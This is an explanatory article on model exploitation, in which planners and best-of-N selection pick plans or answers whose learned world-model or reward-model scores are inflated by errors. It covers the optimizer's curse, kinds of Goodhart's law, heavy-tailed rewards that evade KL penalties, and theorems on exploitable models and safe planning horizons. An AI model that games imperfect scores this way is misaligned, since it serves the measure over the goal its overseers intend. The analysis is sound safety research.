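# Will stronger planners exploit the flaws in their learned world models?

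## What is the worry about stronger planners and learned world models?

A learned world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes given actions. Some AI agents, mostly in robotics and games, choose what to do by searching for a plan that the model predicts will turn out well. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a case where this search went wrong. The agent had to pass through a door into the next room, and the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal. When the researchers ran the plan in the simulator, the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

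This failure is usually called model exploitation. The agent chooses a plan, or a general policy for acting, because the model wrongly rates it above one that is better in reality. A plan that the model predicts will succeed but that fails in execution is called an adversarial plan. The worry is that stronger planning could make behaviour worse even as the predicted outcomes improve, because a search that covers more plans has more chances to find one that the model overrates.

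Interest in world models has spread well beyond the robotics laboratories where the problem first appeared. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists Genie, which learns interactive environments from unlabelled video; Cosmos, which makes predictions for robots and other physical machines; and V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4, whose developers use predicted futures for planning and control.

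### The parts of a planning agent

Such an agent needs a world model to predict outcomes, an evaluator to score them, and a planner to search for the actions with the best score. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a system small enough to train on one graphics processor in a few hours. One neural network, the encoder, compresses each camera frame into a short vector of numbers. Another, the predictor, takes that vector and an action and outputs the vector for the next frame. Because the system predicts these compressed vectors and never the images themselves, it is a latent world model. The user supplies the goal as an image, and the planner looks for

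$$a^*_{1:H}=\arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $a_{1:H}$ is a sequence of $H$ actions, $\hat z_H$ is the predicted vector after the last of them, and $z_g$ is the vector of the goal image. The horizon $H$ is how many steps ahead the planner looks. The evaluator is the squared distance on the right. Apart from the current frame and the goal image, everything in the formula comes from the learned networks, so a prediction error that shrinks the distance counts as much as real progress towards the goal. Other agents use a reward model as the evaluator, or a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state.

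Agents use world models in two main ways. A planner can use the model to search for a sequence of actions each time the agent has to decide. Maes and colleagues do this with replanning, so the agent executes only the first few actions, observes the result and searches again. The other way is to train a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, on experience that the model generates. Once training ends, the agent can run the policy without the model.

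Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy this way for a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. In early experiments, the policy found ways to move that stopped the model's monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The researchers could adjust the randomness of the model's predictions. At the lowest setting, the policy survived an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 in the model, but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 of a policy that acted at random. This gap is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because at this setting the model's monsters never fired whatever the player did. At a much higher setting, the policy scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

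The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats both uses as one problem. A trained policy and a planner both choose actions that can take the model into states far from its training data.

### How the search works

Many of the planners in current experiments use the cross-entropy method, which *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) traces to work by Rubinstein in 1999. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences from a normal distribution, runs each one through the world model, and keeps the few whose predicted outcomes score best. It then resets the distribution's mean and spread to match those few and draws again. After some rounds the samples cluster in one small region, and the planner returns a plan from that region.

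Tian and colleagues used settings from released software, with which the planner draws 300 sequences per round, keeps 30 and runs for 30 rounds, scoring 9,000 plans for one decision. The method uses only the model's scores, so it treats deserved and undeserved high scores the same way. An error that inflates a plan's score in an early round can also shift where the planner samples next.

Tree search suits problems with a limited set of distinct actions, such as board games. The planner builds a tree of possible futures, with the present state at the root and a branch for each action. In each pass it walks down from the root, favouring actions that have scored well, actions it has seldom tried, and actions rated highly by a policy prior, which is a learned guess at good actions. The prior steers the search towards familiar behaviour. When the planner reaches a state that is not yet in the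 tree, it gets a prediction from the world model and a score from the evaluator, then averages that score into every branch on the path back to the root. After hundreds or thousands of passes, the agent usually takes the action that the search visited most. MuZero, the DeepMind system that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, runs this kind of search inside a learned model. Averaging softens the effect of any single inaccurate score, but the search still favours actions that have scored well.

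### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting trouble from stronger planners runs as follows.

1. Every learned world model and every learned evaluator is wrong somewhere.
2. A planner that takes the best-scored plan tends to pick plans whose scores are too high.
3. Stronger planning reaches more of these plans.
4. World models and evaluators do not improve fast enough to offset this.
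5. The resulting failures threaten safety and do not merely lower performance.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, since a model learns from finite data and the world contains situations outside that data. Under premise 2, scattered errors become a systematic problem, because errors that make a plan look worse than it is do little harm if the planner passes the plan over. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes a task in which the planner must swing a ball on a string into a cup. A common failure is that the planner tries to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The learned model often overestimated the reward in these experiments, while planning with the true model produced no such overestimates.

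The size of the effect has to be measured. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, and finds small differences across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper says this is probably because the horizon was short and the agent replanned at every step. One pendulum task is weak evidence, but it shows that a planner can maximise predicted return in an imperfect model without obvious damage.

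Premise 4 is the easiest for an optimist to dispute. Someone can accept that planners exploit errors, and that stronger planners exploit more of them, but still expect the problem to shrink because the models improve at the same time. Premise 5 needs a separate argument, because a robot arm missing a cube is an example of poor performance and doesn't show that the same mechanism would lead a capable system to cause serious harm.

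### Four meanings of "stronger"

Premise 3 is ambiguous because a planner can be stronger in several ways, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

The simplest way to make a planner stronger is to give it a larger search budget, so that it scores more candidate plans or runs for more rounds. Tripling the batch in the settings above gives 27,000 scored plans per decision, and doubling the rounds gives 18,000. The model stays fixed, so experiments that change only the search budget test premise 3 most directly.

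Longer horizons also cause a separate problem, because the model feeds each prediction into the next one. Maes and colleagues note that errors build up as the horizon grows. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by training policies on imagined sequences of different lengths. Single-step sequences kept much of the benefit of using a model. The model was accurate enough for sequences of 200 steps, yet these gave worse policies than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Some of this decline would occur even if nothing selected for errors, so poor results at long horizons don't by themselves prove exploitation.

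A planner can also have a better optimiser, one that drives the predicted cost down more efficiently. Because neural networks are differentiable, a planner can compute how a small change in each action would change the predicted outcome and adjust the whole plan accordingly, without thousands of samples. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared such a gradient-based planner with the sampling-based cross-entropy method on a maze task. As the gradient-based planner optimised its plan, the model's predicted distance to the goal fell but the distance in the simulator for the same plan did not, so the gap between them widened. Under the cross-entropy method there was practically no gap. The paper's main explanation is that gradient steps lead smoothly into states that the training data never covered. The comparison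 rests on 50 trajectories in one maze, which is too little evidence to conclude that sampling is safe in general.

The last meaning of "stronger" is a more capable agent that understands its own model. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom policy is a faint precursor. It received the model's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. But the policy was a linear function with 1,088 parameters, and it did not understand the state it could access. An agent that knew where its predictions were unreliable could use that knowledge to avoid those places as well as to exploit them. Premise 3 is therefore much less obvious when a planner gains understanding than when it gains more samples.

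### Where the term comes from

The problem is older than deep learning. In 1996, Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* drew on control theory's distinction between controllers that assume their model is perfect and controllers that allow for its uncertainty. He tested both on moving a simulated cart quickly to a target while keeping a pole balanced on it. A controller that treated a model built from 50 data points as perfect succeeded from 12 units away but crashed from further out, because the path that looked best in the model strayed far from the data. A controller that allowed for uncertainty, starting from the same 50 points, succeeded from 17 units away. It never dropped the pole, and over three trials it roughly halved the penalty it was minimizing as new data came in. Schneider was concerned with safety in the ordinary engineering sense.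 He wrote that errors in a simulation may do no harm, but physical systems often have states that are catastrophic even during learning.

A year later, Atkeson wrote in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that planning "seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost". He was teaching a robot arm to swing a pendulum upright, starting from a human demonstration. A planner that had to obey the model exactly did not work at all with the flexible type of learned model he wanted to use. When he let the planned path depart from the model's predictions but penalized the departures, the robot succeeded on its third trial.

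In the following years, researchers mostly wrote of "model bias". The verb "exploit" became common when they began to use deep neural networks as world models. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, found training on simulated robots highly unstable, and traced this to policies that exploited regions where the model had too little data. They explained that the standard remedies for overfitting fall short because they make a model reliable on new data of the same kind as its training data, while policy optimisation leads to situations where data is scarce. They instead trained several models on the same data and switched among them at random when generating imagined experience, so that a policy could not exploit the errors of any one model.

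In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber described their "adversarial policy", and Arumugam, Abel and colleagues proposed the name "planner overfitting" in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, though it did not displace "model exploitation". In 2019, Janner and colleagues described "model exploitation" as a problem that several recent papers had raised, but reported that they could not find it in their own system. On Hopper, a policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. They attributed this to using short imagined sequences. Their paper helped establish the term, but it is also evidence that careful use of a model can avoid the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a trade-off in which an agent that learns from a model needs less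 real experience but risks model bias.

Attacks by outsiders are a different problem. Tampering with a robot's camera images or training data may make its world model mispredict, and the defences against this concern access and inputs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which formally defines exploitation, distinguishes harm caused by adversaries from harm caused by the optimiser itself. Tian and colleagues borrow the word "adversarial" from research on images that fool classifiers, but in their experiments the agent's own planner finds the errors during ordinary planning, without an attacker.

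## Why does picking the best-scoring plan favour the model's errors?

A planner that picks the best-scoring plan will overrate its choice on average, even if the evaluator's errors are as likely to be too high as too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. That option usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

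In their simplest illustration, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The choice does no harm, because the options are equally good. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values spread apart. According to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) to the original figures, it is 0.54 when the values are one unit apart, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three units apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. Overestimation is therefore worst among options of nearly equal value, where a wrong choice does the least damage, so a planner whose predicted returns exceed its actual returns may still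 be choosing well.

### An evaluator that is always a little wrong

Premise 3 depends on whether extra search makes the executed plan worse, not only on whether the plan falls short of its predicted score. Two small calculations show that extra search can make the executed plan better or worse.

In the first, the evaluator is noisy. The true value $V$ of a randomly drawn plan is standard normal (mean zero, standard deviation one). The score is $S=V+X$, where the error $X$ is also standard normal and independent of $V$. The planner draws $N$ plans and executes the one with the highest score.

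Let $M_N$ be the expected value of the largest of $N$ standard normal draws. It is about 1.54, 2.51, 3.24 and 3.85 for $N$ of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The variances of $V$ and $X$ add up to 2, so the winning score averages $\sqrt2\,M_N$. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of any given score:

$$E[V_{\text{winner}}]=E[X_{\text{winner}}]=\tfrac12\sqrt2\,M_N=\frac{M_N}{\sqrt2}$$

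The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.09, 1.77, 2.29 and 2.72, and its expected overestimate is the same size. Both grow with more search. The gap between the winner and the best plan drawn also widens, from 0.45 at $N=10$ to 1.13 at $N=10{,}000$. This counts as model exploitation because errors make the planner pass over better plans, even though more search always improves the expected result.

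Larger errors slow the improvement but don't reverse it. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's expected value is $M_N/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, which still rises with $N$. The gains shrink as $N$ grows because $M_N$ grows very slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies how language models choose among sampled answers, uses the classical result that $M_N$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ and approaches it as $N$ grows.

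### An evaluator that is rarely but badly wrong

Now suppose the evaluator scores ordinary plans exactly, and their values again follow a standard normal distribution. One plan in 1,000 is an adversarial plan, which gets a score of +10 and is really worth −5. An ordinary plan practically never reaches 10, so an adversarial plan wins whenever the planner draws one. The planner avoids them all with probability $0.999^N$, in which case it gets the best of $N$ ordinary plans. Otherwise it gets −5:

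$$E[V_{\text{winner}}]=0.999^N M_N-5\,(1-0.999^N)$$

| Plans scored | Noisy evaluator: winner's true value | Mostly exact evaluator: chance of an adversarial winner | Mostly exact evaluator: winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.99% | −5.00 |

With the mostly exact evaluator, the value of the chosen plan peaks at about 1.9 when the planner scores around 50 plans. It falls below the value of a randomly chosen plan before the planner scores 500.

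The evaluator that leads to disaster does better on the usual measures of accuracy. Its mean squared error is 0.225, compared with 1 for the noisy evaluator, and it ranks two random plans correctly 99.8% of the time, compared with 75%. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about best-of-$N$, a method in which a language model generates $N$ answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. With 64 answers, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, a region that hardly affects average accuracy. They also prove that if two evaluators differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, the expected results can differ by at most the range of possible values times $1-(1-\delta)^N$. That last factor is the same as the chance of an adversarial winner above. A flaw confined to the top thousandth of scores therefore has little effect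 on the expected result until the planner scores something like a thousand plans.

Real planners search on that scale. With the cross-entropy settings that Tian and colleagues used, the planner scores 9,000 plans per decision. If those plans were independent draws, the planner would almost certainly encounter a flaw that affects one plan in 1,000. It would encounter a flaw that affects one in a million in only 0.9% of decisions, but an agent that replanned 100 times would have a 59% chance of encountering it at least once.

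### Light and heavy tails

The two evaluators differ in how often they make very large errors. In a light-tailed error distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an error falls very quickly as its size increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

A plan that scores 8 might be worth 4 with an error of 4, or worth 0 with an error of 8. If both value and error are standard normal, the first is about nine million times more likely, because each further unit of error is much less probable than the last. A high score is then good evidence of a good plan. If the probability of an error instead falls with the fourth power of its size, an error of 8 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 4, while a true value of 4 is still about 3,000 times rarer than a value of 0. The plan is then nearly 200 times more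 likely to be worth 0 with an error of 8 than to be worth 4 with an error of 4.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for an agent that picks at random among all options scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the chosen option falls back to the average across all options if the errors are heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if they are light-tailed. Both theorems assume that error and true value are independent. The heavy-tailed result also requires the errors to have a much heavier tail than the true values, and the light-tailed result requires true values with no upper bound.

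Gui and colleagues obtain a similar result for best-of-N when true values are bounded, as they are in many tasks. With independent normal errors, the chosen plan's true value approaches the best possible as N grows. With errors whose probability falls exactly exponentially, it levels off above the average, because once a score exceeds the highest possible true value, a higher score is no further evidence of a better plan. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

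These limits can lie far beyond any practical budget. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 candidates, using heavy-tailed errors with an adjustable tail. With heavier tails, the curve clearly rose and then fell. With the lightest of these tails it did not fall, although the theory says it eventually must. They conclude that a curve still rising at the largest budget tested may fall at larger budgets.

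A heavy tail also undermines a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model against a learned reward often penalise it for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces something with an enormous score. The same argument would apply to a planner whose policy prior acted only through a penalty of this kind.

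Best-of-N is less exposed to this problem because it can only choose among the options it has drawn. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the expected winning score grows only as a power of $\log N$ for a broad class of rewards, which includes some heavy-tailed ones but excludes power laws. This limits how far scores can inflate, but it does not guarantee that the true value keeps rising.

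How heavy the tails are in practice has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a language reward model called Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed. The errors of a world model that feeds its own predictions back in for many steps could be distributed quite differently.

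### When the largest errors fall on the worst plans

Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of a plan's value waste the planner's search, but in the limit its choice is no worse than a random one. The mostly exact evaluator leads to far worse choices because its one large error is always on a terrible plan. When error and value are related in this way, the planner can choose badly even if the errors are light-tailed.

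Kwa and colleagues give a small counterexample. True values are standard normal. The evaluator makes normally distributed errors on plans worth between −1 and 1 and scores all other plans perfectly. Its errors average zero at every true value and have light tails. Yet under strong selection, the expected value of the chosen plan falls to the average value of zero, because only plans worth between −1 and 1 have errors that can raise their scores enough to be chosen. Kwa and colleagues think a link between error and value also explains why quality fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments, even though the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed.

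If errors are largest on the worst options, picking the best-scoring plan can be worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues simulated this with normally distributed errors, and in four of six settings the result declined within 512 candidates. The largest decline ended below random selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the expected true value can fall without limit as selection strengthens. In their example, the errors have zero mean and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail at worse values.

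For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with $N$ and then falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

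$$N^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

This only approximates the crossover and does not give the exact peak, but it shows how sensitive the safe budget is to the difference in means. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and the means by 2, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates. If the means differ by only 1, it comes at about 7.

Planning in a world model plausibly has this structure. Predictions are least reliable for plans that leave the training data, so the scores of unfamiliar plans vary more. Where most unfamiliar plans are also bad, as with Schneider's cart and pole, they correspond to the wrong answers. In a task where unfamiliar plans are no worse than familiar ones, the large errors would do less harm.

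El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case that amounts to planning in a model with one wrong number. A recommender shows a user one item per round for 100 rounds, and the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The model used to select the recommender gives the user's original taste a weight of 50 instead of the true 5, so it underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the model's score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate that scored highest in the model got 61,099 there but only 986 with the true weight, where the best candidate would have scored 56,539. Their formula for satisfaction rises very steeply when an item almost matches the user's taste, so small mispredictions can greatly reduce satisfaction. They do not present the simulation as strong evidence about real systems.

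### The kinds of Goodhart's law

Researchers often call these effects Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and the measure used in its place.

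Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The simple model of it assumes normal noise, as the noisy evaluator does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because a planner can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. Smith and Winkler recommend the same remedy. For the noisy evaluator, this means halving every score, which removes the expected disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner still executes the same plan.

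In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the learned relationship was only an approximation, adequate for the cases in the data, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant model the second case with a goal that equals the measure plus one constant below a threshold and plus a different constant above it. The mostly exact evaluator fits this model, with constants of 0 and −15. A planner that knew about the change could use Bayes' rule very effectively here, since it would treat a score of 10 as a warning. But a planner with data only from ordinary plans has no reason to expect the change, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

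Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Making an answer longer then raises its score without making it more informative. A world model trained only by watching could pick up similar misleading associations.

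Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that has different goals from whoever chose the measure and takes the measure into account when it acts. A planner running the cross-entropy method has no goal other than the score, so its failures are regressional, extremal or causal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that adversarial effects were not expected in its experiments because the models were too weak to cause them, and that its results may not extrapolate to models that could.

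### How much search is too much?

Theorists have tried to work out the right budget for best-of-N when the scorer is imperfect. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the chosen answer falls short of what a better policy would produce. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary samples, and $C$ measures how rarely the sampler produces answers like those of the better policy. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The best $N$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, so it becomes about four times as large when the typical error falls to an eighth. Huang and colleagues also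 prove that results on some problems do worsen at the rate of the second term. This is a worst case, and results with another scorer that has the same average error could keep improving indefinitely as $N$ grows.

Sriraman and Block (2026) are more positive about best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge an answer by its win rate, which is how often it beats an ordinary sample, and show that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is close to the best any method can do. They agree that too large an $N$ does harm. Win rate suits chat answers better than robot plans, because it counts a disastrous plan and a slightly worse one equally as losses.

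Their remedy is to draw many candidates and choose at random from a fixed top fraction. Best-of-N can make an option up to $N$ times as likely to be chosen as under plain sampling. Choosing from the top 2% caps that factor at 50, however many candidates the planner draws. With the mostly exact evaluator, adversarial plans would make up 5% of the top 2%, and the expected true value would settle at about 2.1, higher than best-of-N achieves at any $N$. With the noisy evaluator, the same rule would yield about 1.7, whereas taking the top score among 10,000 plans yields 2.72. The cap therefore helps only if rare, large errors are the main danger. Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, which makes higher-scoring answers more likely without always taking the top one, and prove that its guarantee also holds as $N$ grows.

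A developer could instead look for the budget at which results peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection strengthens, but locating the peak requires samples of the true reward. For a planning agent, that means executing plans, including some that may fail badly. A decline after the peak may also be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues examined real answers and reward models across several kinds of checkable task and found few such failures, all in code generation.

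These results only partly carry over to planners because they assume independent draws, whereas the cross-entropy method uses the best-scoring plans from each round to decide where to sample next. If plans similar to an adversarial plan also score well, later rounds can sample closer to it and find errors much rarer than one in 9,000. If similar plans score poorly, later rounds may move away from it.

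The range of the score also matters. If an agent scores plans by their predicted distance from a goal image, as the one built by Maes and colleagues does, the best possible score is zero. No adversarial plan can therefore outscore a plan whose predicted outcome matches the goal exactly, and once many plans score close to zero, the score works more like a pass mark. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses selection with a pass mark, where the system picks at random among the candidates that pass. With a small search budget, the system does almost as well as it would with a perfect check, but as the budget grows, false passes limit its success rate. If 1% of plans are good and all of them pass, while 1% of bad plans also pass, the success rate levels off at about 50%. Searching more after that doesn't improve the outcome or make it worse.

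## Can any imperfect world model be safe to plan in?

A planner can still choose well if its world model's errors leave the ranking of policies intact, as they would if the model underestimated the value of every policy by the same amount. But *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, proves that when the planner can choose from a wide range of policies, almost no imperfect model avoids ranking a worse policy above a better one. It also works out how far ahead a planner can look before the misrankings could become large.

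### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The paper studies transition models, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. The value $J_T(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect if transitions follow model $T$. Reward that arrives $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as immediate reward, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below one. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

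$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If $T$ is the real world and $T'$ is the learned model, an agent that trusts the model will choose $\pi'$ over $\pi$ and do worse. The reward function is the same in both inequalities, so the mistake comes entirely from the model's predictions. The definition sets no minimum size for the mistake, and neither policy has to be one a planner would seriously consider.

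The theorem makes two exceptions, for trivial models and for equivalent ones. A trivial model gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for planning. Two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. An imperfect model can be equivalent to the real world, for example if it mispredicts only the colour of walls and colour never affects reward. Models like MuZero's, which learn to predict rewards and values, rely on a related idea. All other pairs of models are exploitable if the set of policies contains an open region, meaning some policy together with every policy obtained by slightly changing its action probabilities. A nontrivial model that treats some unequal policies as equal must therefore also reverse the order of others.

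### Why a reversed pair almost always exists

The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the gradient of the value is the direction of change that raises the value fastest. The real world and the learned model each have their own gradient. Unless the two gradients point the same way, some small change to the policy raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality. The model then wrongly ranks a policy a small step in that direction above one a small step in the opposite direction from the same point.

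Such a pair can be avoided only if the gradients point the same way throughout the region. The paper proves that the two models are then equivalent everywhere. Value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and if a relationship between functions of this kind holds throughout a small region, it holds across the whole space.

The theorem applies even to policies that are close to optimal and to policies that are nearly deterministic, so the reversed pairs are not limited to bad or erratic policies that no competent planner would choose. Value changes smoothly with the action probabilities, so if a policy's value is well within some tolerance of the best, sufficiently similar policies are also within that tolerance, and together they form an open region. The same holds for policies that take one action at least 99% of the time in every state, because the probabilities of a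 policy that takes its main action 99.5% of the time can be adjusted slightly in every direction without falling below 99%.

An imperfect model can be safe to plan in when the planner chooses from a narrower set of policies. The paper gives an example with three states, one of which pays a reward, and considers only policies that take a certain action with the same probability in every state. These policies differ only in that probability, so they don't fill an open region. Blending the true transitions with 30% uniformly random jumps leaves their ranking unchanged. Another transition model, which the researchers found by computer search, completely reverses the ranking.

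### The link to reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had already defined the corresponding problem for reward functions. A faulty reward function is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward function. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are all equally worth cleaning. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone scores some unequal options as equal but never reverses a ranking. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

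Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem for rewards instead of transition models. Their proof relies on value being linear in the reward, so that doubling every reward doubles every policy's value. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because a change in where the agent goes first affects everything that follows. The gradient argument works without linearity and yields Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

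Whenever a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward could have reversed it too. Suppose $\pi$ is really better than $\pi'$ but the learned model ranks them the other way. Let the new reward for each state and action be the discounted number of times $\pi'$ takes that action in that state in the real world, minus the same count for $\pi$. An agent with a perfect world model and this reward would also rank $\pi'$ above $\pi$. This construction reproduces the mistake about one pair of policies, not the learned model's whole ranking.

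The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the true reward is one point for each press of a left button, while a faulty reward gives the point for pressing the right button instead. The faulty reward wrongly ranks "always press right" above "always press left". No error in the transition model could cause this, because under the true reward, always pressing left earns a point at every step, wherever the presses lead. Transition errors matter only when reward depends on where the agent ends up.

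The two problems also differ when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but useful reward function is then always unhackable. They change the true reward gradually until two policies tie, and stop before any pair reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small condition missing from the original statement, and gives a counterexample to the same guarantee for transition models. In the counterexample, one policy takes the rewarded action in both of two states, another in neither, and a third in only one. Every possible transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so no model's ranking can differ from the true one. This also means that no model is exploitable in this example, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that finite sets of policies are dangerous.

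Even so, a planner can exploit a model's errors with only two policies to choose from. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and another gives no reward and has no exit. In reality, action A keeps the agent in the rewarding state, and action B sometimes moves it to the dead end. A model that swaps the effects of the two actions will rank "always B" above "always A". But a planner that scores 9,000 plans is comparing a finite set, so the theorem doesn't prove that the model misranks any of them.

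### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since many reversals may be too small to matter, the paper also defines a graded version. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. The model error $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the learned model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. It runs from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for one that is completely wrong somewhere. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

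$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The effective horizon measures how far ahead reward still counts, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps and 0.99 gives 100. If $\varepsilon=1$, the most reward the agent can earn in a single step, the formula simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.01 then allows 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so making the model a hundred times more accurate lengthens the horizon only about nine times.

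The safe horizon grows this slowly with accuracy because the tolerance stays fixed while the total reward at stake grows. A reversal of size 1 is 9% of the highest possible return over 11 steps but 1% over 101. If the tolerance is set at 10% of the highest possible return, the same bound gives a safe horizon of $1+1/(9\delta)$, which grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

| Model error $\delta$ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the highest return |
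|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The formula rests on the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two similar models. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved it to decide when an agent had visited a state often enough to trust its model there. The usual later version can give bounds too loose to be useful. With an effective horizon of 100 steps and a model error of 0.05, it allows a value error of up to 495, although no policy can earn more than 100.

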